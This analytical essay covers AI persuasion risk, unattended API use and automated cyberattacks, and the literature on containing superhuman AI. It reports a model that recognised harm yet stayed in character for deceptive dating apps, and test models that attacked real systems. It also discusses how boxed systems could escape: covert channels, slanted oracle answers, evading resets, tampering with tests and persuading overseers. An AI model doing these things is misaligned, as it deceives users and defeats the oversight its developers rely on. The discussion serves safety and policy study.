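Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company checks for this partly through manipulation experiments, and it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. That judgement involves a large extrapolation, because an experiment in which people can lose a few dollars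 cannot directly measure severe harm. The threshold also concerns misuse by people, so it does not cover the separate problem of a model manipulating its own overseers.

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework of December 2023 listed persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness as a medium risk, only slightly above low. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the framework.

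OpenAI said the framework now covered only severe harms, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said that persuasion did not meet the criteria and that it would deal with the issue through its usage policies, rules for model behaviour and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

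Etzioni told Fortune that OpenAI's decision made little sense when language models were becoming more persuasive, and he wondered whether the company was putting revenue first. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, said in the same article that the decision ignored people for whom persuasion is especially dangerous, such as children.

If the worry is mass political persuasion, OpenAI's decision looks better now than it did at the time. The eight-week experiment suggests that covert argument by a chatbot has little effect, and nobody has shown harm on the scale that the framework requires. But besides being a harm in itself, persuasion can defeat the safeguards against the other risks on the list, for example when a model talks an employee into approving something dangerous. Usage policies don't prevent this, because no customer has broken a rule. A company that wants to rely on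 human approval should test how often its models can talk people into giving it, whatever risk category it puts the test under.

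## The argument against letting programs operate AI systems

Human approval protects people only if a human is there to give it. An API lets a customer run a model with nobody watching, and Tegmark's rule against a public API would prevent this.

### What an API changes

Someone who uses a chatbot types a question, reads the answer and decides what to do about it. With an API, a program takes over all of this:

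1. The program sends the model some text, such as a customer's complaint and a question about whether it deserves a refund.
2. The model returns a reply.
3. The program acts on the reply by a rule that its author wrote in advance, perhaps by paying the refund.
4. The program sends the next request, which may include the result of what it has just done.

A person writes the program that operates the AI system and may look over the results once a month, but nobody has to read anything between requests.

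Most obviously, a program lets one customer hold thousands of conversations at once. It can also keep doing dull work that would make a person bored and careless. Much fraud and hacking is work of this kind, such as trying the same thing on a thousand websites. So is plenty of honest work, such as checking invoices, which is one reason businesses want APIs.

A customer can also build a model into a product that the model's developer never sees. The developer receives the text of each request, but doesn't see the screen on which the reply appears or what the customer has promised its users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Claude operated about three-quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages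 to at least 25,000 real people. According to Anthropic, the studio's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and neither the deception nor the charges were visible from inside any one conversation. This only partly excuses the model, because in a few conversations it identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character anyway.

Finally, the program that sends the requests may itself be an AI system. One model can divide a large job into parts and hand them to other copies of itself, so a bad instruction can pass through several systems before a person reads it. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes attackers who ran a team of AI agents in this way.

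### A day of requests

Suppose a company runs 1,000 sessions in parallel, and each sends one request every ten seconds. Each session sends 8,640 requests a day, for a total of 8.64 million. A person who types one message a minute for eight hours sends 480, so it would take 18,000 people to send as many.

The number of errors depends on how often the model gets something wrong:

| Error rate | Errors a day in the company's program | How often one person typing would meet an error |
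|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,640 | Every two working days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 864 | About once a month |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 9 | About once in eight years |

If the model makes one error in a million replies, a single user could reasonably call it perfect, yet the company would have more than 3,000 errors a year. Most might be trivial, such as a complaint filed in the wrong folder, but the errors matter more if each reply triggers a payment.

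Hiring people to read the exchanges would not solve this. Someone who spent 30 seconds on each could read 960 in an eight-hour day, so reading everything would take 9,000 people. Reading a random 1% would take 90. They would estimate the error rate well and soon notice a common fault, but about 99% of the errors would still go through unread.

Volumes like this are realistic. Anthropic says at the peak of one campaign in 2026, operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had nearly 3 million exchanges a day with Anthropic's models, about a third of the number in the example.

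### Misuse, and the loop that makes an agent

Tegmark's worry about "nefarious actors" counts against APIs in particular, rather than chatbots in general, only if a shortage of labour is part of what holds such people back. For many kinds of harm, it clearly is. The dating apps sent about 170,000 messages a day, enough to keep 350 people typing full time. But someone who wants a single dangerous recipe needs only one answer, which a chatbot can supply just as well as an API can.

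A separate argument applies even if no one intends harm. A language model by itself only produces text, which has no effect until someone acts on it. A short program can take that person's place. It gives the model a goal, prompts it for the next action, carries out that action, reports the result to the model and repeats. This loop turns a system that answers questions into an agent, and the customer decides whether to build it, regardless of what the developer intended.

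Auto-GPT, a free program that the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, did this with GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. Within two weeks someone had used it to create ChaosGPT, the failed attempt to destroy humanity that Tegmark mentioned in his essay. ChaosGPT searched the web for information about nuclear weapons, posted threats on Twitter and got no further. The episode is almost no evidence of danger, but it supports the premise about loops well, because OpenAI had sold access to a model that answered requests and outsiders turned it into an agent almost at once.

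Simple arithmetic helps to explain why such agents achieved so little in 2023. If a task takes 50 steps, and the agent cannot recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing is its success rate per step multiplied by itself 50 times:

- At 95% per step, it finishes 8% of tasks.
- At 99% per step, it finishes 61%.
- At 99.9% per step, it finishes 95%.

A fairly small improvement in the model can therefore turn a useless agent into a reliable one, even if the interface stays the same. A developer who judged an API safe for one model would have to reassess it for the next.

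Developers now also sell products with the loop built in. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can work for hours on one instruction. A company could follow Tegmark's rule by offering no public API and still sell a product that runs unattended. The argument about loops is therefore an argument against unattended operation, and an API is only the most convenient way to get it.

### Automated attacks in 2025 and 2026

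The best-known early case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that the group had got past Claude's safeguards and used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, succeeding in a handful of cases. It estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations a second. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions. In one stage, an operator worked for two to ten minutes and Claude for one to four hours.

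Having nobody read Claude's replies also caused problems for the attackers. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Many security specialists did not believe the account. Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would let other organisations check whether the same attackers had entered their systems. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried American senator that he was being manipulated by people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies asking for them. In TechRadar's *Experts cast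 doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, said he refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could.

The complaint about missing evidence was fair, because outsiders could not check the campaign and a figure such as 80% to 90% depends on how one counts work. Some critics made a stronger claim, which has since become less convincing. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises their view that AI agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input, and that automated attacks were little better than tools that had existed for decades.

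In October 2026, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, a researcher with no AI model to sell, watched an automated hacking campaign as it happened. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026), a Reuters report, describes the findings. A Chinese-speaking hacker gave AI agents fewer than 100 characters of instructions and directed them at shopping sites in four countries. In about three weeks, the agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into those of more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. Reuters identified the victims itself from the hacker's records.

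Fagerland put the cost at about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in. A success typically took the agents around 23 hours, so the successes alone took some 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person, which illustrates the labour premise.

The damage is less clear, since Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Deere said it had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and another victim said the affected site held only product support pages. Breaking into 100 neglected websites is also easier than breaking into one well-guarded bank.

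Other cases from the same autumn suggest that this one was not a fluke. One criminal's team of agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). *ARTEX and Friends* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) advises defenders on "machine-speed intrusions". An attack on the coding platform OpenCode affected 1.4% of its users and cost some of them as much as $1,700 (Forlini, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, Fortune, 2026).

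Programmatic control may be what separates dangerous users from the rest. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that technical skill no longer distinguished high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. They differed in orchestration, meaning how well they coordinated AI systems and other tools. This supports Tegmark's decision to give the API its own rule.

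### The API as a point of control

Some people who share Tegmark's worry about misuse draw the opposite conclusion. They want developers to offer powerful models only through interfaces like an API, because the model then stays on the developer's computers. The developer can record or refuse each request, limit how many a user sends, or close the account. If the developer releases the model weights instead, anyone can run the model on their own computer, and the developer can do none of these things.

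OpenAI used this argument when it began selling access to GPT-3. In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over releasing the model:

- The income would pay for research, safety and policy work.
- Models of this size were too expensive for most small organisations to run themselves.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily, and could begin with a few customers and widen access later.

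The original API was also much more restricted than a modern one, and it began as a private trial. Before an application could go live, OpenAI reviewed how risky and open-ended it was, who would use it, and how its maker planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI considered applications especially easy to abuse if they let people generate large amounts of text on any subject, and it suggested remedies such as shorter outputs and a human in the loop. OpenAI therefore offered programmatic control while trying to limit the unattended, large-scale use that makes it dangerous.

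By watching its customers, OpenAI also learned that misuse of the API often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, according to its *Language model safety and misuse*. A developer that has released its model's weights has no comparable record of how people use the model.

Shevlane (2022) turned this practice into a general theory in *Structured Access*. Structured access means letting people use a model without giving them enough information to make their own version. It needs two kinds of control. Use controls limit who may use the model, for what and how much. They can be part of the model, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, or part of the procedure around it, such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls, which they could otherwise do by retraining the model until it no longer refuses.

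The theory explains why developers can't get the same result by releasing only part of a model. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive text. Its makers published the model without the last piece of code it needed to write anything. Some users could not run it, while others found a substitute for the missing code online and had a complete, working model. Shevlane argues that there is no "sweet spot" at which instructions for a technology give people enough knowledge for its good uses but not its bad ones. Developers also can't take information back or stop the people who have it from passing it on.

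This is a good argument for preferring an API to released weights. But Tegmark's rule is about whether to have an API at all, which is a different question for the reasons shown in the table.

| How a developer offers the model | Can outside programs run it unattended? | Can the developer record, limit and cut off use? |
|---|---|---|
| To nobody outside the company | No | Yes |
| Through a chat window only | With difficulty, by imitating a person at a browser | Yes |
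| Through an API | Yes | Yes |
| As released weights | Yes | No |

A chat window gives the developer every control that an API does without encouraging automation, so the point-of-control argument cannot by itself justify an API. An API has to be justified by its usefulness to businesses, researchers and programmers, which is very large, and by controls that work well enough to make up for the extra risk.

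Another objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies too much power over who may use an important technology. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He adds that giving everyone a copy lets people use it as they like but gives them no say over how others use theirs. Employers, police forces and states may also gain more from a freely available tool than ordinary people do, since employees can't use AI to monitor their employer. These are reasonable answers, but companies still make most decisions about access today.

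### What open weights do to this reply

The point-of-control argument depends on someone cut off from the API having no alternative. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Fortune that attackers can turn to "similarly-capable open models", which may be harder to set up but cost less. Banning a criminal from a commercial model achieves very little if a free one is good enough for the crime.

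The October hacker seems to have used both Claude Code and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If the hacker paid for Claude when a cheaper model was available, Claude was presumably better at some of the work, and losing access would have set the hacker back. This suggests that bans can be useful even when free models exist. Control over a commercial model is worth roughly the difference in capability between that model and the best free one, which is largest for the strongest models and shrinks as free models catch up.

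Open models also help defenders. During the July 2026 intrusion, Forlini reports, Hugging Face asked a closed model for help, but the model's guardrails blocked the request. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that governments may need to restrict open models because of the risk of devastating cyberattacks. The Hugging Face case suggests that such restrictions could leave victims dependent on a company whose filters cannot distinguish them from attackers.

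An API can also be used to create models that its controls don't cover. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Shevlane warned of this in 2022 and suggested quotas as a defence. In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven laboratories based in China of doing it secretly and on an industrial scale. It counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba's campaign between May and July, and also named Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai. A model trained this way acquires some of Claude's skills but not its safeguards.

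Freely downloadable models weaken both Tegmark's rule and the reply to it. Withholding a model's API protects people much less if an equally good model is free to download. Both arguments are strongest for the most capable models, which have no free equivalent yet.

### Identity checks and usage limits

Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a physical government ID before they can use its advanced models through the API. Each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. OpenAI said it wanted to prevent unsafe use while keeping advanced AI available to developers in general.

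Anthropic checks fewer people. According to its help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, it asks for a physical photo ID and possibly a live selfie, but only in certain cases, such as access to particular capabilities. A spokesperson said that the June 2026 change to its privacy policy concerned a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). By September, Anthropic was also checking accounts that showed signs of reselling access or operating from countries it does not serve.

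An identity check establishes who opened an account, which may not be who is using it. An API key works like a password, so anyone who steals one can send requests in its owner's name. Anthropic describes criminals who used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Resellers also open accounts in bulk and sell access to people the developer would turn away.

Usage limits have the same weakness. Alibaba's operators spread nearly 3 million daily exchanges over more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 860 per account, one every 100 seconds. A limit of 1,000 a day would not have stopped the average account and would have annoyed many honest programmers. Limits work only if new accounts are hard to get, and identity checks make them harder to get. Under OpenAI's rule, a network that wanted 3,500 verified organisations within three months would need 3,500 different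 IDs. Criminals can buy stolen identities, but that adds expense and gives investigators more to find.

Developers also use classifiers, programs that try to recognise dangerous requests, but large volumes make this difficult. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of the 8.64 million daily requests in the earlier example is harmful, and that a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1 in 1,000 of the rest. It would raise about 8,700 alarms a day, only 78 of them real. Blocking every flagged request would mostly affect innocent customers. Looking for patterns across thousands of requests is much more informative, and Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time.

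### Tiered access and restricted release

For some skills, it matters more who is asking than what they ask. Anthropic found that its classifiers worked well on the biological subjects they were designed to restrict, but were much less useful for research on new chemical compounds, because a request looks the same whether the research leads to a medicine or a poison. The company concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities is through trusted-access programs, which give vetted users more access than the public gets.

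Tiered access means judging people and institutions instead of requests. That is probably easier, but it will favour a researcher at a famous university over an equally honest one at an unknown company. Institutions can also be a source of risk. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in countries it considers adversaries, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses.

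The strictest control is to withhold a model from the public. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, and reported no attempts to distil either. Fable, its strongest model on general sale, has tighter safeguards against hacking than Anthropic's older models. Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on either the Mythos or Fable family.

These results are encouraging, but they show little about how much misuse the controls prevent overall. Zhipu's researchers tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker. Fable's safeguards worked, but at least some of the activity moved to other models. A company that guards its newest model and leaves older ones easier to abuse can expect more misuse to shift to the older ones.

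Bans have a similar record. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days investigating and banning accounts as it found them. It later banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba's operators, who quickly moved to another. Bans slow attackers down, cost them money, and give developers a reason to warn victims. But the published figures, like those for the test incidents, count only what companies noticed. Nobody has published a good estimate of the share they miss. A developer would have to test for it, for example by hiring people to misuse its API in secret and counting how many it caught.

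All of these controls are aimed at customers, so they don't apply when a developer's own software runs the model, as it does in training and testing. Mythos 5 attacked real systems in tests even though the public had no access to it.

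## Whether a system more capable than people could be contained

Long before any dangerous AI system existed, philosophers and computer scientists wrote about how its developers could control it. They usually considered the hardest case, a system more capable than the people guarding it, and asked whether any method could contain it while keeping it useful.

The capabilities that matter for containment are the few that could get a system out, mainly finding flaws in software and persuading people. A system could be better at these than the people containing it, even if it did most other work badly. It could also design better medicines than any chemist and still be very bad at escaping.

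### The oracle proposal

An oracle is a proposed AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) argued that keeping an oracle confined and getting accurate answers from it is a strictly simpler problem than making a free-acting system safe, and that confinement gives people more tools for controlling it.

The basic protection is physical. The oracle runs on a sealed computer with no network and no machinery to control, and it reaches people through one narrow channel, such as a text screen. Armstrong and colleagues thought every oracle should have this protection, but that it would not be enough, since the people who read the screen can act on the oracle's behalf. They therefore considered further checks:

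- The keepers mix in test questions whose answers they already know, to see whether the oracle tells the truth.
- They leave a "honeypot", something the oracle would find valuable, in a place where it has no permission to go.
- They put the same question to several differently built systems and compare the answers.
- They reset the oracle after each run, so that it can't carry a plan from one conversation into the next.

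Test questions would catch an oracle that lies often, but probably not one that waits to lie until it matters most. Suppose one question in ten is a test and the oracle cannot tell which. If it lies 20 times, there is a 12% chance that none of the lies is caught. If it lies only once, on the most important question, that chance is 90%. Comparing several systems' answers helps only if the systems would not all give the same wrong answer, and systems trained on similar text might well give the same one. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that an oracle might have many ways to get around a reset.

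Some of the problems they found concern the meaning of words. A rule such as "take no actions" requires someone to define which effects count as actions, because any computer uses electricity, warms the room and changes what is on its screen. Time is another example. Most people would not call it a crime to end a life painlessly a microsecond before its natural end to achieve some other good. A system that could redefine its own units of time might apply the same reasoning to someone with decades left.

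An oracle might also have reasons to influence the world through its answers, even if it had no wish to escape or hurt anyone. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes an oracle that aims to be as accurate as possible. More computing power would make it more accurate, so it might slant its current answers to get more. An oracle that aims to answer as many questions as possible might steer people towards easy ones.

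Armstrong and colleagues judged the methods they examined, apart from the physical measures, to be insufficient, problematic or even dangerous. They still thought researchers should explore oracles, because the alternatives looked harder, and they concluded that creating superhuman AI "may turn out to be potentially survivable".

### Simulated worlds and safe questions

The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in 2010 that developers should first build advanced AI inside a simulated world. The system could act freely there while people watched, and they would give it access to the real world only if it proved benign. In the ideal version, which he called "leakproof", nothing could get out. Information about people would also have to be kept from getting in, because a very capable system could use even a few human texts to work out how the people overseeing it think.

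Chalmers also described a less demanding version in which the simulated world has simple physics and the AI's thinking runs in a separate program outside that world. The system would not find its own "brain" by studying its surroundings, so it would have a harder time improving itself.

He concluded that a perfect version was impossible, and that a superintelligence that tried to leave would almost certainly succeed. But he thought an imperfect one could still give people time to study early systems, and would be safer than building those systems as robots. Armstrong and colleagues considered nesting simulated worlds, so that a system that broke out of one would end up in the next, but did not find the idea very promising.

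Yampolskiy approached the problem through computer security, where Butler Lampson had described the "confinement problem" in the 1970s. A customer gives confidential data to a program that belongs to someone else. The program returns its results to the customer and sends a bill to its owner, who must not learn the data. But if the program writes the bill, it can hide information in the amount, perhaps by charging an odd number of pence for "yes" and an even number for "no". Security specialists call this a covert channel, a path that was never intended to carry information. It is difficult to close because the owner needs a bill.

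In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) asked how to stop an AI system from communicating without authorisation. He set out levels of security ranging from free conversation to no communication, and recommended an intermediate level based on "safe questions". A question is safe if people could have found the answer without the system's help. For example, a researcher with two possible cures for cancer could ask which to test first. Yampolskiy argued that the answer only speeds up research that would have reached the same result anyway. He also proposed limiting the system to yes-or-no answers, which leave very little room for a hidden message.

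This limits the damage from one bad answer quite well. Suppose each cure takes five years to test and only one works. An honest oracle saves the researcher two and a half years on average. A dishonest one wastes at most five years, no more than the researcher could have lost by guessing wrong. The protection weakens over a long series of questions. A researcher who guessed at 20 choices would get them all wrong about one time in a million, but a hostile oracle that knew the answers could make that happen every time.

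The larger difficulty is finding enough questions of this kind that are worth asking. Before the oracle can help, people have to narrow the problem down to a few good options, which is often the hard part.

### Why a useful answer is also an influence

All these proposals face the same dilemma. As Chalmers wrote in a passage that Sotala and Yampolskiy quote, if an AI system is to be useful to us, "it must have some effects on us". Its answers have value only if they change what someone does, and a hostile or mistaken system could do harm through that influence. The table shows how usefulness and the potential for harm rise together, though not at the same rate. Its entries are judgements.

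| What the system may send out | What people gain | How it could still influence them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | It could not |
| Yes or no, to a question that people chose | A quicker choice between known options | By steering a long series of choices |
| A solution that is hard to find but easy to check | Some very valuable answers | Very little, if only the checked solution gets out |
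| A design or a plan | New ideas | Through flaws that the checkers miss |
| Open conversation | Nearly everything | By persuasion as well |

Containment is most promising when the system's solutions are easy to check. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make a very large number can be hard, but anyone can confirm an answer by multiplying them, whatever the motives of the system that supplied it. A program can likewise check a suitably written mathematical proof. But people also want help with wars, epidemics and the economy, where checking an answer may take years or require trying it out.

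A system that knew nothing about people would have less power to influence them. It would also be less useful, for the same reasons that weaken the case for building AI without models of people.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides methods of control into two classes. Motivation selection tries to give the system safe aims, and includes Russell's approach. Capability control limits what the system can do. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, list Bostrom's four kinds of capability control, and each has a cost or a weakness:

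- Boxing blocks help as well as harm.
- Incentives make the system depend on a reward that people control. It may not trust them to pay, or may worry that they will not notice when it has succeeded.
- Stunting means giving the system worse hardware or less data, which also makes its answers worse.
- Tripwires shut the system down if it becomes too dangerous. They work only if the designers know what danger looks like and the shutdown comes before the harm.

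Tegmark's internet rule is a form of boxing, and his rule against teaching manipulation is a form of stunting. His API rule has no counterpart on this list, which covers the system's own conduct, not what other people's programs might do with it. But Bostrom did warn about misuse, saying that an oracle that worked exactly as intended could give immense power to whoever controlled it.

Using the box only for testing, when nobody needs the system to be useful yet, may not avoid the dilemma. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, argue that testing a system of human-level intelligence or above may itself be unsafe, because some goals would give it a reason to tamper with the test, copy itself onto the internet or persuade its developers to do something dangerous. The paper is unusually practical for its time, and the test incidents of 2026 suggest that its concern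 about the testing stage was justified, although the models involved were not the superintelligences discussed in most of this literature.

Good behavior during a test may be weak evidence that a system is safe, because a system that wanted to leave its box would have every reason to behave well until someone let it out. Yampolskiy concluded that people should never release such a system. That would be the safe choice, but it would mean giving up everything the system could do only outside the box.

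### The 2021 impossibility proof

Alfonseca and colleagues tried to settle the question mathematically. Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is to find a procedure that can determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Running the program is not enough, because one that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what is predicted. The program would run forever if the procedure predicted that it would stop, and stop if the procedure predicted that it would run forever. The prediction would be wrong in both cases, so the procedure cannot exist.

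Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harmful programs would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose that someone has written a checker. For any program and any input, it always finishes and always determines correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. *T* runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program called HaltHarm. It runs *T* on *I* and, once *T* has stopped, carries out an action that harms people.
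4. If *T* stops, HaltHarm goes on to do harm. If *T* runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful action.
5. Give HaltHarm to the checker without running it. If the checker finds it harmful, *T* must stop. If the checker finds it harmless, *T* must run for ever.
6. The checker has now solved the halting problem for *T* and *I*, which could have been any program and any input. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there is no such checker.

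To extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program that a computer can run and that at least one of its possible actions would harm people. Predicting whether the machine will do harm is then at least as hard as predicting this for HaltHarm. They conclude that no single procedure can solve the containment problem in every case.

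### What the proof leaves open

The mathematics is sound, but the paper defines "containable" in an unusual way. A machine counts as containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act in all other cases. Sealing the machine in a computer that let nothing out would prevent every harm, and most people would call that containment, but it would not meet the paper's definition because it would also block harmless actions.

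A cautious checker can use this difference by approving only the programs it can show to be harmless and refusing all others. Something similar works for the halting problem. A checker that approves only programs that go through a fixed list of instructions once will never approve one that runs forever, although it will reject many useful programs that would have stopped. A cautious checker could refuse HaltHarm because it contains a harmful instruction, without working out whether *T* ever stops.

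Engineers can close a channel without predicting how a system would use it. For example, removing a computer's network card blocks anything the system would have sent through it, including messages the engineers would not have anticipated.

The proof is also about all possible programs, on an idealised computer with unlimited memory, so it doesn't show that any particular system is beyond analysis. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of the "busy beaver" problem, which is to find the very simple program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No procedure can solve this for every size. When they wrote, about 40 programs of one small size were still undecided, but an online collaboration settled that size in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. A problem that is unsolvable in general can therefore still have answers in cases that people care about. This is no reason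 to expect that anyone could analyse a superintelligence, which would be vastly more complicated than a busy beaver.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept much of this. They say that people could use approximate methods, with an error rate that might be very small but would never be zero. They also point out that we already run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and that nobody's phone has started a nuclear war. But they doubt that this record would carry over to a superintelligence. They also reject limiting it to the kinds of program that engineers know how to verify, because they argue that a machine able to help with climate change or epidemics would need to take in the state of the world and run programs of any kind.

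This is a fair reply to anyone who hopes to prove a superintelligence safe by reading its code. It is less convincing as an objection to a narrow channel, because keepers can restrict a machine's output without understanding the machine. They face the difficulty of prediction only when they try to judge what an answer will lead people to do. Keepers can therefore apply rules about an answer's form, such as requiring a yes or a no, more reliably than rules about its consequences.

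Yampolskiy (2022) draws on several fields to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He may well be right, but full control is a very high standard, and partial control may still be useful. People buy safes, for example, even though manufacturers rate them by how many minutes they resist a burglar with good tools.

Turchin (2021) gathered more than 50 AI containment measures from the literature and arranged them in several levels of defence, as engineers do in a nuclear power plant. He thinks that together they might contain a system of roughly human ability, though not a superintelligence, and he suggests a safe operating threshold that developers should not let the system exceed. Developers would have to measure the relevant abilities reliably and stop at that threshold, which commercial pressure would make difficult.

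### If only some developers contain their systems

Even perfect containment protects the world only from the system being contained. Suppose 20 developers can each build a dangerous system, and each has a 95% chance of containing it. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that all 20 succeed is about 36%.

Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that everyone would try to contain such a system. Containment makes a system less useful, so its owner always has a reason to let it do more. In financial trading, a firm that waits for a person to approve each decision loses to one that doesn't. Armies face the same pressure with weapons that must react in seconds. Someone who is dying, or losing a war, might release a system they know is dangerous because a small chance of rescue is better than none. Some developers might also free their systems on principle, because they believe an advanced mind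 should be free.

An oracle can also gain control without anyone deciding to release it. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe APACHE, an expert system that advised doctors. As doctors came to trust such a system, following its recommendations could become routine, and a doctor who disagreed would find it increasingly hard to say so. Officials who want to avoid blame also have reason to follow a machine's advice to the letter. A person would still decide whether to act on the system's answers, but that would no longer add much protection.

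This is a strong argument against relying on containment alone, but a much weaker one against any one developer using it, since each contained system is one less danger. It also gives supporters of containment a reason to want laws that require it of all developers.

The usual reply is that containment gives researchers more time. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a consensus among the writers they surveyed that outside restraints might do this with less advanced systems but would be useless against a true superintelligence. How much time researchers gain depends on the pace of progress. If a box could hold systems up to four times as capable as today's, by some measure, and capability doubled every six months, the box would work for one year. That year would be worth very little unless researchers used it to find out how to give systems safe aims, rather than to build the next system.

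Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore recommend containment as a first line of defence, with some hesitation. They suggest developing cheap containment software so that a team that unexpectedly built a powerful system would have some protection ready. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) later proposed guidelines for such software, which is meant to resist leaks, manipulation of the staff and attacks from inside the container. However, a team that installed it might feel that it had done its duty and take more risks than it would have without it.

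Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a plan that would not need everyone to cooperate. The first team to build a safe question-answering system, or oracle, could use it to become powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Some safety researchers regard this as the real purpose of an oracle. But everyone else would have to trust that team with more power than any government has had, which is the danger Bostrom warned about.

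### Tools that answer and agents that act

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to be a tool like Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but does not drive the car. He argued that people were wrong to imagine it as a captive. A tool shows its result to a person, who can ignore it, whereas an agent would carry out the best action it found. On this view, a tool doesn't need to be contained because it has no aims of its own and nothing to gain by tricking its user.

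One objection to building a tool instead of an agent is that the tool's summary of a plan may leave out a drawback that people would have cared about. Bostrom argued that a tool powerful enough to replace an agent would need to search possible plans very cleverly, and that the search itself might start to behave like an agent, for instance by seeking more computing power. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a planning tool has to make the best use of its owner's resources, including the tool itself, so its best plan may be for the owner to let it act.

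The essayist Gwern Branwen makes the best-known argument from competition in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Part of it is economic. Customers want the whole job done, so a product that does it will usually sell better than one that gives advice. Human approval also takes up a larger share of the total time as the machine gets faster. If an AI system takes 50 minutes to do a task and a person takes 10 minutes to check it, removing the check saves a sixth of the total time. If the system becomes 100 times faster, the task takes half a minute and the check still takes 10, so removing the check saves about 95% of the time. A company that keeps the check will then take 21 times as long as a rival that doesn't.

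The people who check a system's work may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly won because the human on the other side made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

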